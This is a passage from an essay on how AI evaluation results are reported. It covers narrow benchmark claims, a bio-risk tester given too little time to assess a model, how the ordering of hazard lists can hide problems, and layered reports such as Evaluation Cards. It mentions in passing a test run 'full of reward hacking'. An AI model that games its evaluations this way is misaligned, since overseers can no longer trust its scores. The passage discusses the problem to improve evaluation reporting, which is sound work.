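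However, a company that wants to buy the agent needs to know whether it can repair new faults in the company's own software. The narrow claim does not cover that, but many readers will assume that it does. Journalists may also drop the conditions when they quote the 73.0%. A narrow headline therefore works best with the four measured items beneath it, because they show how far the test result might be from the ability that readers care about.

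SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, recently disclosed a confounder in specific terms. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed receiving only four, although the standard it follows says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers can infer from these details that the testers may have missed capabilities. A general remark about limited time would have conveyed this much less clearly.

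### Whether ranking lets authors hide items

An author can mislead readers through the order of a list. In the example, the developer could leave out the harness and put the ungraded attempts first, so that readers think the score is probably too low.

The order of the hazards can mislead readers even if the author is honest. The table ranks them by estimated size, which puts contamination last at 3 points. But that estimate has a margin of error of 10 points, so contamination could have added nearly 13 points, more than any other item. Ranking by the largest plausible effect would put it first. Authors should choose the ranking rule before they see the results, and the largest plausible effect is usually the better rule because it does not move a hazard down the list for being poorly checked. A hazard that nobody has measured belongs at the top unless the author can defend a limit on its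 size.

The sixteen hazards that the author dropped also need a limit on their combined effect. Each could move the score by up to 1 point, so together they could move it by up to 16, though they would probably partly cancel out.

A full list in an appendix lets outsiders see what the author left off the short list. Authors can also remove the need to make some choices. In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) check for test notes that closely resemble other notes in the data. The result depends on how similar two notes must be to count as near-duplicates, so they plot it for a range of thresholds, which prevents anyone from picking only one that makes the result look good.

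A developer can hide its most serious problem in an unranked list by placing it fourteenth out of twenty, and later point out that it disclosed the problem. Ranking forces the developer to make claims that can be proved wrong. If a report states that the harness adds less than 2 points and an outsider measures 7, readers can see the error. The risk of such a finding deters exaggeration only if outsiders can run the test or read the records.

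### Layers for lay and expert readers

A layered report gives non-specialists the few items that could change the conclusion and gives specialists the rest. Evaluation Cards, the framework by Reuel and colleagues, does this with two views of the same record. The default summary view might show that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The research view lists which settings are missing and, when two scores conflict, which settings differ between them.

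For each benchmark, the summary also gives what it measures, its intended use and one "main caveat". Allowing only one caveat forces the writer to decide what matters most. But the caveat is about the benchmark, so it would be the same for a careful run and for one full of reward hacking. A summary of a particular score also needs a caveat about the run that produced it.

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues ask developers of medical language models to state what they measured, how they measured it and what is still unknown. They separate required, recommended and optional fields, which could give specialists more detail without adding to the required fields. They also want a release to be blocked if its documentation has become less complete, until the developer restores the missing information. This would prevent details from disappearing between versions, but it could encourage developers to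 fill fields with boilerplate.

Many people will read only the summary, so it must not support a stronger conclusion than the full record does. An evaluator can test this before publication by giving the summary to one group of specialists and the full record to another, then asking both how likely the claim is to hold in a rerun. If the group with only the summary is clearly more confident, the summary has left out something important. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed generally liked Evaluation Cards, but the team has not yet run the systematic usability tests it plans for the framework.
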